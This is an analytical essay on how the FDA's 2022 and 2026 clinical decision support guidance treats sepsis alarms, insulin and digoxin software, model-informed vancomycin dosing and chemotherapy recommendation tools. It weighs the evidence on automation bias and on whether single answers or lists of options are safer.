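The first four rows come from Wong and colleagues, who set the threshold to catch 60% of cases. The last row comes from Dutta and colleagues, whose lower threshold caught 82% but led to more false alarms. The first Epic version would do much worse. If 70 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the 2021 results imply that it would catch 23, miss 47 and raise about 169 false alarms.

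The table's figures cover all visits, not just admissions. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and the program classified most of them easily. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the area under the curve was only 0.75. A hospital that used the alarm only on its wards should expect less accurate results than those in the table.

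The table also leaves out some of the earliest cases. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who had already developed sepsis by then. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The alarm could not have helped these patients, although many of them were presumably so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without it.

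The table counts each patient once, however many times the score crosses the threshold. If each high score counts as a separate alarm, clinicians would have to respond to between 24 and 69 alarms to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours. This way of counting probably explains why *Transforming sepsis management* gives about 109 alerts per true case for the first version, although 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Hospitals can reduce the burden by silencing repeat alerts, and Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause. But a patient may get worse during the pause, and a clinician who doesn't know about the pause could take the silence as a good sign.

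### Trusting the alarm, ignoring it and trusting its silence

If clinicians at Michigan treated every alarm as a diagnosis, about 165 of every 1,000 patients would get unnecessary treatment for sepsis, which is an error of commission. The treatment would usually be antibiotics and fluids, with some risk of side effects and less attention for other patients. If clinicians instead spent five minutes checking each alarm, they would spend about 16 hours on 190 patients to find the 25 with sepsis. Five minutes per patient is manageable, but the total could be a heavy burden on a busy ward. The lack of time that the FDA worries about may come more from the number of alarms than from the urgency of any one of them.

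Critics of the automation-bias argument can object that clinicians dismiss many alerts, so neglect may be the more common failure. This is plausible, since a Michigan physician who assumed that every alarm was false would be right 87% of the time. But she would lose the benefit of the program, because an alarm roughly triples a patient's probability of sepsis, from 4% to 13%. That increase is a good reason to examine the patient, but not to start treatment without an examination.

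A program can still cause errors of omission when it gives no alarm. At Michigan, 16 of the 41 patients with sepsis had no alarm in time, and a nurse who relied on the program to find sepsis might be slower to notice them. Only about 2% of the patients without an alarm had sepsis, which is half the average risk, so the lack of an alarm is some evidence against sepsis but doesn't rule it out.

A clinician can ignore a sepsis program's alarms and still trust it when it raises none. She learns from experience that most alarms are false and that the program is right about 98% of the time when it stays silent. The 98% figure makes the program seem more reliable than it is, because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, a program that never raised an alarm would still be right about 96% of the time. So evidence that clinicians dismiss alarms doesn't show that they are free of automation bias.

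Whether treatment is delayed more by ignoring true alarms or by trusting the absence of an alarm depends partly on how early the alarms come. At Michigan, the score crossed the threshold a median of 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics. If clinicians ignored every true alarm, 25 patients might each be treated about seven hours later. Trusting the absence of an alarm would cause the same total delay if the 16 missed patients were each treated about 11 hours later. At Emory, where the median was only 1.4 hours, a delay of about two hours for each missed patient would be enough.

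The comparison is rough because it treats medians as averages, assumes that clinicians who heed an alarm start treatment at once, and leaves out the harm from false alarms. Still, it suggests that neglect is the larger danger when alarms come many hours early, and that errors of omission become relatively more important when alarms come late.

Automation bias is therefore only part of the reason to regulate these alarms. An alarm that misses 40% of cases can harm patients if clinicians trust it too much. A reviewer who considered only this over-reliance would overlook the harm that an alarm can cause when it is wrong seven times out of eight and wears out the people who respond to it.

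### What device review can add

The history of Epic's first version is a good argument for outside review. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time the 2021 validation found it less accurate than earlier reports indicated. A requirement to show evidence of performance before sale might have revealed this sooner, and someone other than the vendor and its customers would have examined the evidence.

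In 2024 the FDA authorised one sepsis program, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which helps clinicians assess the risk of sepsis. But a review before sale has limits for software that each hospital retrains. When such software caught 60% of sepsis cases at a hospital in Oregon and another in Michigan, a flagged patient was twice as likely to have sepsis at the Oregon hospital. No single figure from before the sale could have predicted both results. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

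A score's accuracy is also weak evidence of how much clinicians will rely on it. The silent test at Mass General Brigham was a good way to measure the model, but it couldn't show how clinicians would respond to it. A device authorisation based only on the score's accuracy would also leave out that response, even though the FDA regulates urgent software because of how people respond to it.

Hospitals could fill some of this gap. A hospital could first run an alarm silently and record how quickly clinicians treat the patients it misses, then measure this again once the alarm is live. If missed patients wait longer in the second period, clinicians may be taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. The hospital could also compare antibiotic use in patients with false alarms across the two periods, to help detect errors of commission.

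For software that claims to be outside device law, the FDA notes under Criterion 4 that developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. At the March 2026 town hall, Deoras said the agency might request such information if it doubted that a product met the criterion, but had no specific recommendations on what the testing should show. A developer could therefore show that nurses understand an explanation without measuring whether they read it during a night shift.

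### The alarm in the 2026 guidance

The FDA kept the sepsis and stroke alarm in the 2026 guidance as example 11. The two stroke programs are examples 26 and 27. The agency dropped a line from the 2022 text that listed time-critical alarms among the outputs that fail Criterion 3, but it still considers all three programs devices.

It now says that each of them "does not meet Criterion 3 or 4". That could mean that the alarm fails one of the two criteria or both. The second reading is correct, because the slides by Faruq and Deoras list the alarm as failing "Criterion 3 and 4".

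Software that fails Criterion 4 is not eligible for enforcement discretion. The sepsis alarm's regulatory status now depends on whether the clinician has time to review it.

This could lead the FDA to treat two programs differently even though they give the same answer. Suppose a physician enters a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results into a diagnostic program, and it names sepsis because every alternative is highly improbable. That program closely fits one of the agency's examples of enforcement discretion. If a similar program runs in the background, finds the same pattern of results and alerts the physician, it matches example 11 and remains a device.

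The patient needs treatment equally soon in both cases, so if urgency alone decides the matter, the first program should also fail Criterion 4. The FDA has not said whether it would. The agency could defend the difference by pointing out that the first physician is already thinking about the diagnosis, while the second may be in the middle of another task.

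## Insulin dosing and digoxin toxicity software

The FDA's guidance has no general rule for software that calculates doses or recommends drug treatment, so developers have to work out which of its scattered examples their product resembles. The main examples concern insulin, digoxin and intravenous fluids for hospital patients.

### A mealtime insulin calculator

Example 30 in the 2022 guidance is a program for people with diabetes. It calculates a bolus, the insulin dose taken with a meal, from the carbohydrate in the meal, the user's blood glucose level beforehand and the physical activity the user expects. The FDA treated the program as a device because its user is not a health care professional, it gives a specific treatment output, and it supports a time-critical decision.

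The first reason is enough by itself, so the example can't show how much the automation-bias argument would matter alone. An identical calculator for nurses would have been a better test, but the FDA didn't include one.

The agency also exercises enforcement discretion for some patient software. Jessica Paulsen explained at the FDA's October 2022 webinar that this policy covers software that helps patients manage their condition without suggesting a specific treatment. A food diary might qualify, but an insulin calculator that recommends an 8-unit dose presumably doesn't.

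The insulin program is example 28 in the 2026 guidance. The FDA now says the program fails Criterion 3 because of its user and Criterion 4 because of urgency, and no longer lists the specific output as a reason. The agency didn't explain the deletion. It kept its general rule against a single treatment output, so a single dose probably still fails Criterion 3.

The guidance's preference for lists does not suit this program. A patient who sees "6, 8 or 14 units" has to guess which dose to take, which puts her in more danger than seeing "8 units" would.

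The urgency reason is also odd. Criterion 4 concerns whether an HCP can review the advice, and no HCP is involved here. Users usually have a few minutes to check a mealtime dose, since they can delay the meal. The FDA may have been thinking of how quickly a wrong dose causes harm, but that is different from how long the user has to check the dose.

### Checking the dose

Suppose a woman is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Her doctor has told her to take 1 unit of insulin for every 10 g. Her glucose is 220 mg/dL, her target is 120, and each unit lowers her glucose by about 50. The second column shows the correct dose, and the third shows the result if someone enters the carbohydrate ratio as 1 unit per 5 g.

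| | Ratio of 1 unit per 10 g | Ratio of 1 unit per 5 g |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin for the meal | 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units | 60 ÷ 5 = 12 units |
| Correction for high glucose | (220 − 120) ÷ 50 = 2 units | (220 − 120) ÷ 50 = 2 units |
| Total | 8 units | 14 units |

Six extra units are dangerous. By her settings, a single extra unit would take her from 120 to 70 mg/dL, roughly where low blood sugar begins. She would have to eat another 60 g of carbohydrate, as much as the meal contains, to offset all six. If she doesn't, she could become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness. Mealtime insulin works over several hours, so she can still eat sugar if she notices the symptoms, but after a late dinner she may sleep through them.

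She could catch the mistake in seconds, even in a hurry, but not by checking the arithmetic, because 60 divided by 5 is 12. She has to notice that the ratio is wrong, or that 14 units is far more than she usually takes for such a meal. That's easy for someone who has had diabetes for twenty years but hard for someone diagnosed last week. So the program needs to show its settings as well as its calculation, and the user needs to know what the settings should be.

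Adjusting for activity makes this harder. If she plans to run after dinner, the program might change the ratio to 1 unit per 15 g, for a total of 6 units. Once she is used to the ratio changing from meal to meal, she is less likely to question an incorrect one.

Injecting the 14 units would be an error of commission, but it might not be automation bias. If she had misremembered the ratio and entered it herself, she would have made the same mistake calculating by hand. If she knew the right ratio but trusted the program's total anyway, she over-relied on the program.

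### Digoxin on both sides of the line

Digoxin slows some fast heart rhythms and strengthens the heartbeat, but the toxic dose is not much higher than the useful one. The flag that the FDA permits covers potassium and magnesium because low levels of either make the heart more sensitive to the drug.

Example 31 of the 2022 guidance is a program that analyses a patient's symptoms, previous diagnosis and blood digoxin level to assess the likelihood of digoxin toxicity. For patients at high risk, it indicates treatment with the antidote, antibody fragments that bind to digoxin. The FDA classified this as a device function and kept that classification in 2026, where the program appears as example 29.

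The potassium flag leaves the prescriber to decide whether to give potassium, lower the dose, choose another drug or make no change. The toxicity program identifies both the problem and the treatment, for a patient who may be in immediate danger. Because the programs differ in both output and urgency, comparing them doesn't show which difference matters more.

Changing the output helps separate these objections. If the toxicity program had listed three responses (stop digoxin and observe, correct the potassium, or give the antidote), the 2022 objection to recommending a specific treatment would not have applied, although the program's finding of toxicity might still have counted as a specific diagnosis. The program would still have been a device because the decision is urgent, and urgency makes it a device now too.

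The decision to give the antidote isn't always time-critical. A patient whose heart is beating dangerously out of rhythm may need it within minutes. When an older patient has slowly accumulated too much digoxin and feels sick but has a stable heartbeat, the physician often has time to repeat the blood test and phone a specialist. The same program could serve both patients, but the FDA treats the whole function as time-critical.

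Even in a fairly urgent case, a physician can look up the time of the last digoxin dose in about a minute. Digoxin takes hours to move from the blood into the tissues, so a sample taken within about six hours of a dose can show a misleadingly high level. If she doesn't check, she may give an antidote the patient didn't need, and the patient could lose the benefit of the digoxin.

The FDA's description of the toxicity program doesn't mention potassium, even though the agency's other digoxin example is about the danger of low potassium. A program that used only the listed inputs might therefore rate a patient as low risk because the digoxin level is ordinary, even when low potassium has made that level harmful. A physician who was reassured by the low rating would make an error of omission. However, the description is only one sentence long, and a real program might well include potassium.

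The permitted flag appears only when a result is abnormal, so its absence can also mislead. If nobody has measured the patient's potassium, the prescriber may see no flag and assume the level is normal. To prevent this, the developer would need to add a second message for patients with no recent result.

### A list of intravenous fluids

Another permitted program interprets a hospital patient's daily basic metabolic panel, a group of blood tests covering salts, glucose and kidney function. It recommends several intravenous fluids that may keep the patient hydrated and prevent acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. It may also suggest follow-up tests. The FDA described the program in the same words in 2022 and 2026.

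If a patient's sodium is very low, the wrong fluid can raise it too fast and cause brain damage, so the program must be on the permitted list for some reason other than low risk. It offers several options, which satisfies the FDA's reading of Criterion 3, and a clinician who reviews blood tests once a day presumably has time to think about them.

The word "prevent" may also matter. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe shortage of insulin has already made the blood acidic, and the patient needs fluids promptly. A program could read the same blood tests and list the same fluids for this patient, but the FDA would probably call the decision time-critical. To stay outside device law, a developer would have to limit the program's intended use to patients who aren't in an emergency, though a tired resident could still use it for one who is.

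### Insulin software in hospitals

Neither version of the guidance has an example of insulin software for clinicians, but the FDA has cleared several such products. Glucommander, made by Glytec, recommends insulin doses for hospital patients, by drip or injection. It can also recommend intravenous glucose or saline, so it overlaps with the fluids program that the FDA permits.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the latest version of Glucommander, which uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. It recommends a dose using the patient's current and recent glucose values, the patient's insulin sensitivity and the prescriber's limits. It never delivers insulin, and the clinician may accept, change or disregard the dose. One of its safety limits applies when a patient is receiving more than 500 units an hour. The program then displays a warning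 of severe insulin resistance and an instruction to contact the attending provider before resuming. This limit catches only extreme cases, so a clinician still has to notice smaller errors, such as a dose that is twice what it should be.

The approved description calls Glucommander's logic an "adjunct to clinical reasoning" and warns against basing any medical decision "solely" on its guidance. This wording is close to the test for non-device CDS, but Criterion 4 is stricter because it uses the word "primarily". A nurse who glances at the patient and then enters the recommended rate has probably relied primarily, though not solely, on Glucommander.

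Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a single recommended infusion rate is a specific treatment output, and changing an infusion for a very ill patient is probably time-critical. Dosing the long-acting insulin that many patients inject once a day is less clearly time-critical, because the clinician has hours to review the dose. Glucommander recommends doses for both, and the FDA assesses each function separately.

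Glucommander's use of repeated glucose readings may be enough to disqualify it from the exemption for decision support software, regardless of automation bias. Software that analyzes a pattern fails Criterion 1, and the FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern. Its examples include a series of troponin tests, which detect heart damage, over 24 hours. Glucommander evaluates "cumulative" glucose values, and nurses often measure glucose every hour or two during an insulin infusion. That looks closer to the troponin series than to a daily metabolic panel. But the 2026 guidance adds that intermittent measurements at single points in time, such as routine vital signs, generally aren't a pattern by themselves, so Glytec could argue that its glucose readings aren't one either.

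Frequent measurement also makes mistakes easier to correct. If the software recommends too high a rate, the next reading should show glucose falling too fast, and the nurse can slow or stop the infusion, but the woman who injected 14 units at dinner can't take them back. A rule based only on the time before a decision doesn't account for this difference.

Glytec sought FDA clearance, so it hasn't had to win this argument. Innolitics' *K101344*, a page on a 2010 clearance for the company, also lists clearances for Glucommander in August 2017 and for a competitor, EndoTool, in April 2014 and December 2024. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) K254102*, the FDA received the latest Glucommander application on 19 December 2025, less than three weeks before it replaced the 2022 guidance, and cleared it on 27 May 2026. These clearances show that the makers treated their products as devices, but not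 which criterion the FDA thinks the products fail.

FDA's *Traditional 510(k) Summary* (2017) gives Glucommander's common name as "Calculator, Drug Dose" but places it under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function. The FDA cleared Glooko's Mobile Insulin Dosing System in the same legal category in February 2018, almost nine months after receiving the application.

Clearance doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has tested how clinicians use the software. For the 2026 version of Glucommander, the FDA compared the product with its predecessor and listed clinical studies as not applicable, which is understandable because Glytec had mainly updated the cybersecurity controls. The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, which Glytec can make without a new application if they pass the agreed tests.

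Some of those changes affect the dose itself. Glytec may adjust the dose for the patient's nutrition and for insulin still active from earlier doses. It will test both changes by running the new rules on past patients' data and comparing the glucose results. For the nutrition change, independent specialists will also review sample cases under some form of blinding, probably without knowing which approach produced each recommendation. Glytec plans usability tests for several other changes, including a new potassium notification. These tests could reveal that nurses accept wrong doses, but only if the testers include some wrong doses.

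### Vancomycin and other drugs that need blood tests

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for serious infections. Too little may fail to cure the patient, and too much can damage the kidneys. Patients clear it from the blood at very different rates, so pharmacists measure its level and adjust the dose, sometimes with software for model-informed precision dosing. The software starts with a mathematical model of how the drug behaved in earlier patients, then updates its estimate for the current patient after each blood test. Frymoyer, Schwenk and colleagues described how an academic children's hospital introduced a commercial program of this kind for vancomycin.

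The last step of the calculation uses the patient's daily exposure to the drug, which is the daily dose divided by the clearance (the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour). If the clearance is 4 litres an hour, 2,000 mg a day gives an exposure of 500 mg·h/L. If a blood test then leads the software to lower its estimate to 2.5 litres an hour, the same dose would give an exposure of 800 mg·h/L, so the software recommends 1,250 mg a day to return to 500.

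Any pharmacist can check that division, but the estimate of 2.5 is harder to check because it combines the blood test with the model. If a nurse took the sample two hours after the dose but recorded it as ten hours, the level would look high for that time. The software would then underestimate how fast the patient clears the drug and recommend too little. As with the wrong carbohydrate ratio, the error is in an input, and a pharmacist can find it in a few minutes by looking up the sample time.

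She usually has those minutes, because although the first dose for a patient with a severe infection may be urgent, a later adjustment normally applies to the next dose, hours away. Under the 2022 guidance, the regulatory status of such software could therefore depend on whether it gave one dose or a list. A program that recommended only 1,250 mg would fail Criterion 3, but it would pass if it also showed 1,500 mg, with a predicted exposure of 600.

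The 2026 policy of enforcement discretion helps dosing software less than one might expect, given that one of the FDA's examples recommends a specific antibiotic and choosing a dose seems a small step from choosing a drug. Read strictly, the policy does not cover software that recommends one of four equally suitable blood-pressure drugs. Exposures of 500 and 600 may both be acceptable, and in that case the policy does not cover software that recommends a single dose either. This is strange, because a clinician who accepts either dose too readily does little harm.

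DoseMe says it has expert legal advice that the Cures Act excludes its program DoseMeRx from the definition of a device, under the provisions for medical data systems and for decision support, and that it doesn't need a 510(k). The first provision covers storing and displaying data, so the case for excluding dose recommendations presumably rests on the second. DoseMe also describes its platform as "FDA compliant", but neither that description nor the legal advice means that the FDA has cleared the program or agreed that it isn't a device.

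The company has registered DoseMeRx as a medical device in Australia and Europe, in the lowest-risk class, and says it follows the FDA's quality rules for device software. An American hospital may therefore get software developed with some of the engineering discipline of a regulated device, but without FDA review.

InsightRX, a competitor, is less explicit. It lists conformity with international standards for device software and self-certification of its Nova program as a low-risk device for the European Union and the United Kingdom. It lists no FDA clearance for Nova. It does list compliance with an FDA regulation on electronic records and signatures, which is separate from device review.

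InsightRX also says that model-informed dosing "doesn't replace clinical judgment", and cites research in which it cut kidney injuries from vancomycin by 75%. A vendor will choose favourable results, and a relative reduction means little unless we know how common the injuries were. But if the benefit is even half as large, regulation that delayed such software would leave some patients with kidney injuries that it could have prevented.

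Criterion 4 could be harder for these products to satisfy than Criterion 3. The FDA recommends that developers describe the patients whose data were used to develop an algorithm, so that a clinician can judge whether her own patient resembles them. InsightRX has a patent on a method for pooling data from different institutions and continuously retraining its models. If the models change, the developer has to update the description, or a pharmacist may rely on an outdated one.

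The evidence for a program can also differ from drug to drug. Tacrolimus, for example, prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. *State of Art of Dose Individualization to Support tacrolimus drug monitoring*, a review, names seven programs that clinicians use to dose it for kidney transplant patients, including Nova and DoseMeRx. Developers or researchers had tested the tacrolimus modules of four of the programs, including DoseMeRx, prospectively before clinical use. A pharmacist who trusts a program because it works well for vancomycin may be extending that trust to a module with much less evidence.

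The FDA has a device category that seems to fit. AI Analytics' *Sparse Sample Pk Profile And Dosing Software*, a copy of an entry in the agency's classification database, describes moderate-risk software that estimates how a drug behaves in a patient and calculates the dose. The entry lists one registered establishment but no cleared 510(k)s. The category suggests the FDA has regarded at least some software of this kind as a device, but it doesn't establish whether a program that meets all four criteria belongs in it.

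### When a dose calculation is simple

Some dosing tools only perform a calculation that clinicians already do by hand. Paulsen said at the FDA webinar that the agency's separate enforcement discretion policy for simple tools covers calculations that are routine in clinical practice.

The mealtime insulin formula is simple and routine, yet the FDA lists the insulin program among the examples of software it intends to focus its oversight on. The adjustment for activity may make the program more than a simple calculation, or the agency may not want to extend the policy to patients who dose themselves. A calculator that gave nurses only the 8-unit sum would have a stronger case for coverage under the policy. Glucommander, which revises its doses as new readings arrive, would have a weaker case, as would vancomycin software that estimates clearance from a model.

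The FDA has cleared software that does only simple arithmetic. Innolitics' *REACH ACCESS TELEMEDICINE DOSE CALCULATOR (K142123)* describes a 2014 program, cleared by the FDA, that trained clinicians use to calculate a dose from the patient's weight. For example, if a drug is given at 2 mg per kg, a 70 kg patient needs 140 mg. The clearance predates the Cures Act, so it doesn't show that the FDA would require clearance today.

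Even this calculation can go badly wrong. If someone enters the same patient's weight in pounds, as 154, the program recommends 308 mg. The clinician can catch the error without reading a validation study, even in an emergency, by looking at the patient, who plainly doesn't weigh 154 kg. But to do so, she has to see the weight next to the dose and compare it with the patient.

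## One chemotherapy drug or a list of drugs

An oncologist usually has days to choose a chemotherapy drug, so the FDA's cancer examples raise the problem of single answers without that of urgency. Two of the 2022 examples use nearly the same information, a patient's diagnosis and a biopsy result that a pathologist has confirmed. One program lists the chemotherapy drugs that the FDA has approved for that type of cancer, and it is non-device CDS as long as it also meets Criterion 4 (independent review). The other names a single approved drug. The FDA listed it as a device (example 29), objecting only that it gives a specific treatment output.

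The FDA mentions only Criterion 3 in Example 29, so by the agency's convention the program satisfies Criterion 4. The oncologist can therefore review the basis for the program's choice, and the maker doesn't intend her to rely primarily on it. That is hard to reconcile with the FDA's view that the program substitutes for her judgment.

### Looking up, ranking and choosing

A program that lists the approved drugs for a cancer does little more than look them up, while one that recommends a single drug has to compare them, and the comparison often depends on what the patient values. One drug may control the cancer slightly longer but cause numbness in the hands more often, which would matter a great deal to a violinist. A single recommendation can hide the choice that a list leaves open. This seems a better reason to prefer lists than automation bias, though the FDA didn't give it.

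The agency couldn't easily have used that reason, because it also permits software that makes the comparison. In another of its cancer examples, the software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. To put one drug first, it has to compare that drug with the others, just as a program that names only one drug does. If the developer hid every drug but the first, the software would become a device even though its calculations hadn't changed.

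Some permitted programs give one answer to the main question and a list only for the details. One identifies the class of over-the-counter drug likely to work best for a patient's seasonal allergies, then lists the medicines available in that class. A cancer program built the same way could choose a class, such as the platinum drugs, and list its members. Another permitted program ranks cancer treatments and recommends that the clinician consider "one or more" companion diagnostics (tests that show whether a particular drug suits a patient), so it may name only one test.

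A list can also shrink to one item without the developer intending it. The look-up program would return one drug for a cancer that has only one approved drug. A related program lets the clinician enter the result of a test for mutations in EGFR, a gene that can drive lung cancer, and identifies the approved treatments that go with the test. The number of treatments depends on the test and on what the FDA has approved. The 2022 guidance didn't explain whether a program that usually gives a list becomes a device when it gives one answer.

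### Testing one answer against several

To test the FDA's claim, researchers could randomise clinicians to see either a program's first choice alone or the same choice at the top of a list. Some first choices would be wrong, and the researchers would count how often each group accepted them. They would also count how often each group rejected a right first choice, because a list could make that more likely.

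The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues came fairly close to this design, and the ranked list did worse than a single diagnosis, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the FDA's claim were true. This is only moderate evidence against the claim, because GPT-4 produced each kind of output separately, so the advice may have differed in quality as well as in the number of diagnoses.

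Research on skin cancer also suggests that the way advice is presented matters. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, Tschandl and colleagues found that an algorithm could improve clinicians' performance, and that how much it helped depended on their experience and on how the program presented its advice. This finding supports the FDA's general idea that two programs with the same knowledge can affect clinicians differently, but it doesn't show that a list is safer than a single answer.

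The review also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies covering 67,700 diagnostic evaluations. Algorithms helped clinicians of all kinds find more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, and non-dermatologists gained the most. As in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, how experienced the user is may matter as much as how many answers the software shows.

### Taking the first item

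A busy clinician may take the first item on a ranked list without considering the others. This may be reasonable, since the first item is supposed to be the best. But if a clinician always does this, the rest of the list offers no protection against automation bias. The FDA cited no evidence on how often clinicians do this.

*Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant skin neoplasms*, a 2020 study of skin growths, gives an idea of how much such a clinician could lose. It reports how often the first diagnosis was right, and how often the right diagnosis was among the first three, for both an algorithm and the attending physicians. The last two columns here are calculated by subtraction.

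| | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis second or third | Right diagnosis not in the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, 10,315 cases | 49.2% | 22.0% | 28.8% |
| Attending physicians, same cases | 68.2% | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Algorithm, a separate set covering 10 diseases | 53.0% | 24.6% | 22.4% |

(The first two rows count every case equally, and the third counts every disease equally.)

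In the first set, a user who always took the algorithm's first diagnosis would be right 49.2% of the time. A user who always recognised the right diagnosis when it was among the three listed would be right 71.2% of the time. The list can therefore add between 0 and 22 percentage points of accuracy, depending on how well the user can tell the diagnoses apart.

A list also has a weakness the FDA didn't discuss. When the algorithm's first diagnosis was wrong, the other two were also wrong more than half the time. A clinician who chose carefully among the three would still be wrong in those cases, and perhaps more confident than if she had seen a single doubtful answer. The attending physicians put the right diagnosis first in 68.2% of cases, so most of them would have done better ignoring the list than taking its first item. These figures are from one algorithm in 2020, and newer ones may be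 more accurate.

The permitted list can mislead in a similar way. It contains only approved chemotherapy drugs, so it leaves out surgery, radiotherapy, clinical trials and the option of no further treatment. An oncologist is unlikely to forget that these exist, but a list of eight drugs can make the decision look like a choice among drugs. Comparing all eight carefully won't help a patient who would be better off with an operation.

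### Lists that show uncertainty

A clinician can't tell from a ranking alone how close the options are. Suppose a program assigns probabilities of 80%, 12% and 8% to one patient's three possible diagnoses, and 36%, 33% and 31% to another patient's. If it shows only the order, the top diagnosis looks equally certain for both patients. The first patient's doctor can reasonably begin with the top diagnosis, but the second patient's doctor needs more tests. Showing the probabilities would make this difference obvious, if they are accurate.

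Another method, which produces what statisticians call a conformal prediction set, gives a longer list when the diagnosis is less certain. For past patients whose diagnoses are known, the developer records the probability that the program gave to each correct diagnosis, then finds a cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities meet or exceed. For a new patient, the program shows every diagnosis with a probability at or above the cut-off. If new patients resemble the earlier ones, the set will contain the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time.

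With a cut-off of 15%, the first patient in the example above would get one diagnosis and the second would get three. Here a short list is informative to the clinician, because it means the program found few plausible alternatives to its first answer. But the 90% is an average, so the set could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases and for far fewer of those with a rare cancer.

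The FDA's 2022 guidance fits this method badly. The first patient's single diagnosis would look like a specific output, so a cautious developer would add a second diagnosis that the method had rejected as too unlikely. The developer would do this only in the cases where the program's confidence was highest, and clinicians could no longer tell those cases from slightly harder ones.

The method is also difficult to apply to cancer drugs. A biopsy can usually settle what disease a patient had, but a medical record can't show which drug would have been best, because it only shows how the patient did on the drug she took. A developer could use the choices of expert oncologists as the correct answers, but the set would then predict what experts prefer, including their shared mistakes. Not knowing the best drug also makes it hard to test whether an oncologist has accepted a wrong one, unless the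 researchers plant an obvious error.

### Adding inferior options

Developers objected to the 2022 rule on practical grounds. The law firm Covington wrote that the rule seemed to require a list of options for every situation, even if only one was appropriate, which made it hard to follow both the FDA and good clinical practice. Another law firm, Frier Levitt, reports that critics saw the rule as forcing developers to build "artificial choice" into tools where clinical guidelines recommended one best option.

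A made-up example shows when adding a second option does more harm than good. Suppose the program's first choice is right for 95 patients in 100. When clinicians see only that choice, they reject it for one of the other five patients. When they also see a second option, they reject the first for two of the five. If they find the right drug whenever they reject the wrong one, the second option helps one more patient in 100. But if it also leads them to reject the right drug for two of the 95, one fewer patient gets the right drug overall.

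The result changes if the first choice is right for only 60 patients. If clinicians again go from rejecting one wrong choice in five to rejecting two in five, the second option helps eight more patients. It is then worthwhile unless it leads clinicians to reject the right choice for more than eight of the 60. Lists are most useful when the program is often wrong, and an artificial option is most likely to do harm when the best treatment is clear.

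Psychologists have found that people sometimes like an option better when they see it next to one that is similar but clearly worse. This "decoy effect" doesn't appear in every experiment. If it affects clinicians, a developer who adds a weak second drug to satisfy Criterion 3 could make them more likely to accept the first, increasing the over-reliance that the rule was meant to reduce.

This objection is weaker for cancer than for many other diseases. Oncologists often have several reasonable drugs to choose from, and stopping chemotherapy may be a serious option for a frail patient. Jessica Paulsen's remark about a lone recommendation to do nothing leaves open whether one drug plus "no chemotherapy" would count as a list. Those two items would reflect the choice facing a patient near the end of life more accurately than a list of five drugs, but "no chemotherapy" would be an artificial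 option, of the kind critics complained about, for an otherwise healthy patient with a curable cancer.

### One antibiotic

The FDA answered the objection in January 2026 with a policy of enforcement discretion for cases where "only one option is clinically appropriate". One of its examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would fail Criterion 1, and the FDA would still regulate it.

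The example is surprising because many infections have more than one suitable antibiotic. Suppose three drugs are standard for a bladder infection, but patients with poor kidney function can't take one of them and patients with a particular allergy can't take another. A patient with both problems has one option left, but most patients have three. A program that always names just one drug meets the FDA's condition for some patients but not others.

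At their town hall in March 2026, Faruq and Deoras said that the FDA would exercise discretion for the antibiotic program "assuming" that it has one clinically appropriate output and meets the other criteria. So the example doesn't establish that choosing an antibiotic usually has one right answer. A developer still has to show, or at least believe, that its product has one clinically appropriate output.

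One solution would be to vary the display by patient. Like the diagnostic program among the FDA's examples, the bladder infection program could show several options for most patients and one drug when the other two are unsuitable. If it also showed why it had ruled out the other two, the clinician could catch an error such as a recorded allergy that the patient no longer has.

Lawyers have read the policy in different ways. Covington gives the example of software that recommends a specific approved drug based on the patient's symptoms and medical history, which would fit many prescribing programs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) presents three of the FDA's other examples as software that could satisfy Criterion 3, but the slides by Faruq and Deoras list the same three programs as meeting every criterion except Criterion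 3.

Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA normally has to invite comments before it makes a major change to a guidance, and that it issued this one without doing so. They think opponents might be able to challenge the guidance in court, but add that some people may take the quick procedure as a sign that the FDA doesn't regard the changes as major.

### What counts as clinically appropriate

Covington, Arnold & Porter and National Law Review all point out that the guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate." Developers could try at least three definitions, and each would give different results for cancer drugs.

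A developer might treat a drug as the only appropriate option if the main clinical guideline recommends no other. Anyone could check this, but guidelines take time to reflect new trials, and two professional bodies may disagree. The developer might instead ask a panel of specialists and require nearly all of them to reject every alternative. That is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but few chemotherapy decisions would meet that standard. A third possibility is to use the program's own estimates for each drug. This definition would be the easiest to apply but the least reliable, because if the program wrongly dismissed a good drug, that mistake would make it seem that only one option was appropriate.

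The FDA would presumably prefer the first or second definition, because elsewhere it emphasizes well-understood and accepted sources. Under either, a program that always names one chemotherapy drug would often fall outside the policy, because the patient could reasonably have received another. The FDA's removal of example 29 in 2026 didn't make such a program exempt, because a specific output still fails Criterion 3.

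### A patient who fits the label

The new guidance has a narrower cancer example. The software checks a patient's diagnosis and confirmed biopsy result, and shows the clinician that the patient belongs to a group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. Faruq and Deoras said that this software meets the first three criteria and is non-device CDS if it also meets Criterion 4. In that case, it doesn't need enforcement discretion, even though it names only one drug.

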